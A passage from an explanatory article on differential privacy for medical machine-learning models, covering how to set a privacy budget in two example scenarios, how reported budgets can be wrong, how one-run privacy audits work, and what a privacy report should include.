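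Finding E is the hard part in practice, because few people know the chance that their diagnosis will leak anyway, and no one can put a sensible price on an informant's life. The formula also works best when the person who takes the risk receives the payment, but most of the benefit of a medical model goes to other patients. The formula is more useful for checking a budget from the second method than for choosing one on its own.

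### A rare-disease model with public weights

Suppose the operators of a registry with the records of 1,000 people with a rare disease want to publish a model that predicts which patients will soon need intensive treatment. Everyone in the registry has the disease, so confirming that someone is in the registry reveals their diagnosis.

The privacy unit should be everything the registry holds about one patient. If the disease is inherited and the registry includes relatives, the whole family is a better unit.

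Anyone can download the weights, so the registry has to plan for a well-informed attacker. It might consider an employer who has obtained a job applicant's medical record from a data breach and sees a 1% chance that she is in the registry. The registry decides that the model must not let this suspicion rise above 3%. The belief formula gives

ε = ln[(0.03 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.97)] ≈ 1.1

with δ set at 10⁻⁵. At this budget, an employer who starts at 50% could reach 75% by the basic formula, or about 56% if the training leaks no more than a single release with Gaussian noise. If the registry finds 75% too high, it should calculate the tighter figure for its actual training run before relying on it. Any later version of the model has to share the same total of 1.1.

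Accuracy is hard to predict. At an ε of about 1, the model trained on the small pancreatic-scan dataset lost only about 4 points of AUROC, but the breast ultrasound model lost more than 17 points of accuracy. The registry is more likely to preserve accuracy if it starts from public weights and trains few parameters. If its records are simple tables, it could try a linear model with noise added to the coefficients, which worked well for warfarin.

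Before training starts, the registry should also decide how accurate the model must be. The minimum might be the accuracy of the scoring system that doctors already use. Without a minimum, the team will be tempted to raise ε until the results look good.

If the model's test score is too low, the registry can look for partners with more patients. If it finds none, it can keep the model in a secure environment for approved researchers. Publishing the model at ε = 8 instead would be a mistake, because a low score doesn't make exposing a diagnosis any less harmful.

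### A chest X-ray model for one hospital

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest X-rays from 30,000 patients and wants a model for its own radiologists. The weights stay on the hospital's servers, and users see only the model's findings.

The unit is again one patient, with all of that patient's X-rays. The most likely attackers are an employee who misuses a login and a thief who copies the weights but not the images. Neither gains much by learning that someone once had an X-ray at the hospital, so the hospital focuses on preventing image reconstruction. It accepts at most a 1% chance that an attacker could recover a patient's image.

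In Ziller's worst case, the limit at ε = 8 was 1.22% for about 10,000 skin images and 0.04% for a much larger radiology collection. These figures make ε = 8 a reasonable starting point for 30,000 patients. The hospital still has to calculate the limit from its own noise, sampling rate and number of steps, and lower ε if the result is above 1%.

The German X-ray model lost 2.3 points of AUROC at ε = 7.89, but its privacy guarantee protected individual images. This hospital would probably lose more AUROC if it protected whole patients.

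If the loss is too large, the hospital, unlike the registry, can loosen the budget or even train without noise and rely on access control, because nobody outside should have the model. However, Knolle's ECG experiments suggest that even a very loose patient-level budget can help prevent false all-clears for returning patients. The hospital could test whether the same is true of its X-rays before giving up on DP.

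This budget applies only while the model stays inside the hospital. If the hospital later decides to publish the weights, it needs to repeat the same steps assuming a different attacker.

### How a stated budget can be false

NIST's guidelines arrange the parts of a DP guarantee in a pyramid, with ε at the top and the privacy unit just below it. The lower levels include correct algorithms, the threat model, and the security of the raw data. Each part depends on the ones beneath it, so a reported ε of 1 means little if the software adds the wrong noise.

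Tuning is perhaps the easiest source of privacy loss to overlook. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their keyboard budgets leave out a "modest amount" of it. Sinha and colleagues did seven training runs for each experimental setting to find good learning rates for VaultGemma, but they don't say in their privacy statement whether ε = 2.0 covers those runs. Leaving out tuning matters more for a small hospital, where every trial uses the same few patients. If each of 20 runs has the noise of a single Gaussian release at ε = 1, their combined ε is about 5.4.

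Abadi's team recommended setting the clipping limit to the median gradient length, but a median calculated from patients' gradients reveals something about those patients. Xu and colleagues estimated the median privately by adding noise to a count of how many phones had updates below the current limit. They then needed slightly more noise in the model itself to keep the same overall privacy guarantee. The increase is less than 0.01% with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7, but it would be about 9% with 100 patients per batch and a multiplier of 4. The method can also stall training, as it did for the first 1,000 rounds of one of their German models.

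Ordinary data preparation has the same problem. Tertulino and Alencar rescaled their features using the whole training set before dividing it among five simulated hospitals. This was harmless because the patients were artificial. If they had been real, the averages and spreads used for rescaling would have come from private data, and the reported ε would not have accounted for them.

The sampling may not match the accountant's assumption either. Besides the mix-up between shuffled and Poisson batches, Desfontaines describes an error in a project that shared electricity data from the company OhmConnect. It started with ε = 6.8 and used a sample of 12.4% of the data. The project multiplied the two and reported 0.843, but that shortcut works only when ε is small. The correct calculation is

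ln[1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)] ≈ 4.72

Even this assumes uniform random sampling. The project also mentioned stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups. If the formula doesn't apply to that, the budget goes back to 6.8.

Google can't choose phones uniformly at random to train its keyboard models, because a phone joins training only when it is charging and on a suitable network. Xu and colleagues therefore used DP-FTRL, a training method whose privacy guarantee depends instead on how many times each phone takes part and how many rounds separate those times. A group of hospitals that can't sample patients at random could also choose a method that doesn't require random sampling.

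Software errors can break the privacy guarantee. A program might clip the average gradient instead of each patient's gradient, or reuse the same random noise. Recovery from a crash can also leak data if the software repeats a step with fresh noise and releases both results, because an attacker can combine them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system designed to prevent this. In the paper's example, a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier, so it can't release a second version of an older result.

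Near and colleagues recommend using existing libraries where possible because DP software, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong. A library helps with clipping and noise, but it has no record of twenty earlier runs and can't detect that one patient has two entries.

### What an audit can prove

An audit attacks the training procedure and calculates how large ε must be to explain the attack's success. Older methods often needed hundreds of trained models, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one.

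The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones went in and may skip any that are unclear. If the procedure satisfies DP with a given ε, and ignoring δ, the number of correct guesses can't tend to be higher than if each guess had an independent chance of being right of

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. A procedure with ε below about 1.6 would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true ε is at least about 1.6. If the developer claimed ε = 1, something is wrong with the proof, the code or the accounting.

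Audits have caught such errors. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested an open-source program for private training and found with near certainty that it did not meet its claimed privacy guarantee.

If the auditor gets only 50 of the 100 guesses right, the lower bound is zero. The true ε might still be 8, because the auditor may have chosen canaries that are hard to detect or used a poor attack. A better audit can raise the lower bound without any change to the model.

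The number of guesses also limits what an audit can show. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score shows only that ε is at least 3.5, so the audit can't distinguish ε = 4 from no privacy at all. Showing that ε is at least 8 would take almost 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

Newer methods get a tighter estimate from the same run. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (2024), by Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri, does this by using the full relationship between an attacker's false alarms and missed members instead of a single ε and δ. The result is still evidence from one attack on one set of canaries.

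The canaries also have to match the privacy unit. To test a guarantee that covers whole patients, the auditor needs artificial patients with several notes each, because single-note canaries could miss leakage that builds up across a patient's file. VaultGemma's memorisation test has a related limitation. Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and detected no copying of the next 50. This result is reassuring about verbatim copying, but it can't confirm that ε = 2.0.

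An upper limit on privacy loss requires a mathematical proof and evidence that the software did what the proof assumes. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer about the software. Daly and colleagues describe an alternative for Google's keyboard, in which phones encrypt their data so that only programs on a published list can process it, inside protected hardware on Google's servers. Anyone can read those programs and check how they add noise. The hardware has known security weaknesses, and the system doesn't show whether the chosen ε is small enough. Still, being able to check the code would be valuable for hospitals that train a model together.

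### What to report

A report should give at least ε, δ and the privacy unit, as Dibia's experts agreed. The unit needs a full description. For example, Google once shared data on people's movements with researchers at ε = 0.66. That guarantee covered only whether a user made a trip between two particular areas in a particular week. According to Desfontaines, the original paper could have given the impression that it covered everything about a user, and the researchers later published a clarification.

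The report should also name the accountant and say whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. It should give the sampling method, noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps, so that others can recalculate ε or work out the risk from a different attacker. Sinha and colleagues report most of these details for VaultGemma. They trained for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.614, and they matched the accountant to their sampling method.

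The report should state how many tuning runs used private data and whether ε accounts for them. Zero is acceptable if the team tuned on public data. The report should also list any other values the team calculated from private records, such as clipping limits or feature averages, and any earlier releases that used the same patients' data.

The report should give results for each patient group beside the overall score, with the number of test patients in each group. The privacy budget for training doesn't cover these results, because they are computed from the test set. If a group has only two patients, its accuracy may reveal whether the model was right about a particular person. The hospital can merge very small groups or add noise to their results.

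Finally, readers need to see how well the same model performs without DP. The baseline should use the same data and design, but its training settings should be chosen separately, so that the difference shows how much DP reduces performance. VaultGemma scored 51.8% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size trained without DP. VaultGemma used an older training recipe from Gemma 2, so DP may not explain the whole gap. A hospital can make a cleaner comparison by training its own baseline inside its secure environment and keeping those weights there.
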